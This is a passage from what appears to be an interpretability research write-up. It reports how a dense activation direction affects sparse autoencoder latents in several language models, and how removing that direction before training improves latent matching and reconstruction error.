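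The partly aligned latents aren't all dense. In Llama-3.1-8B, they fired almost only on the first token of a text. But the result shows that a strong signal in the activations doesn't guarantee meaningful latents, a gap the removal experiment also left open. Gemma 2 2B, the model Sun and colleagues studied most, was less affected. In every run, its SAEs had the same two latents closely aligned with the main direction. Sun and colleagues had likewise found an opposite pair along that direction.

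Sun and colleagues had suggested setting aside capacity in SAEs for dense subspaces. Delisle and Tan did something similar for this one direction. They removed it from the activations before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the models where important latents had been unusually hard to reproduce, between 73% and 99.5% of the top 50 then had a match. The error in the rest of the activation vector fell by 0.8 to 33.9%, depending on the model. Part of that gain came from having one extra number to describe each token. When the SAE had one fewer latent to compensate, 68 to 80% of the improvement remained in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, and nearly all of it remained in Qwen-2.5-7B.
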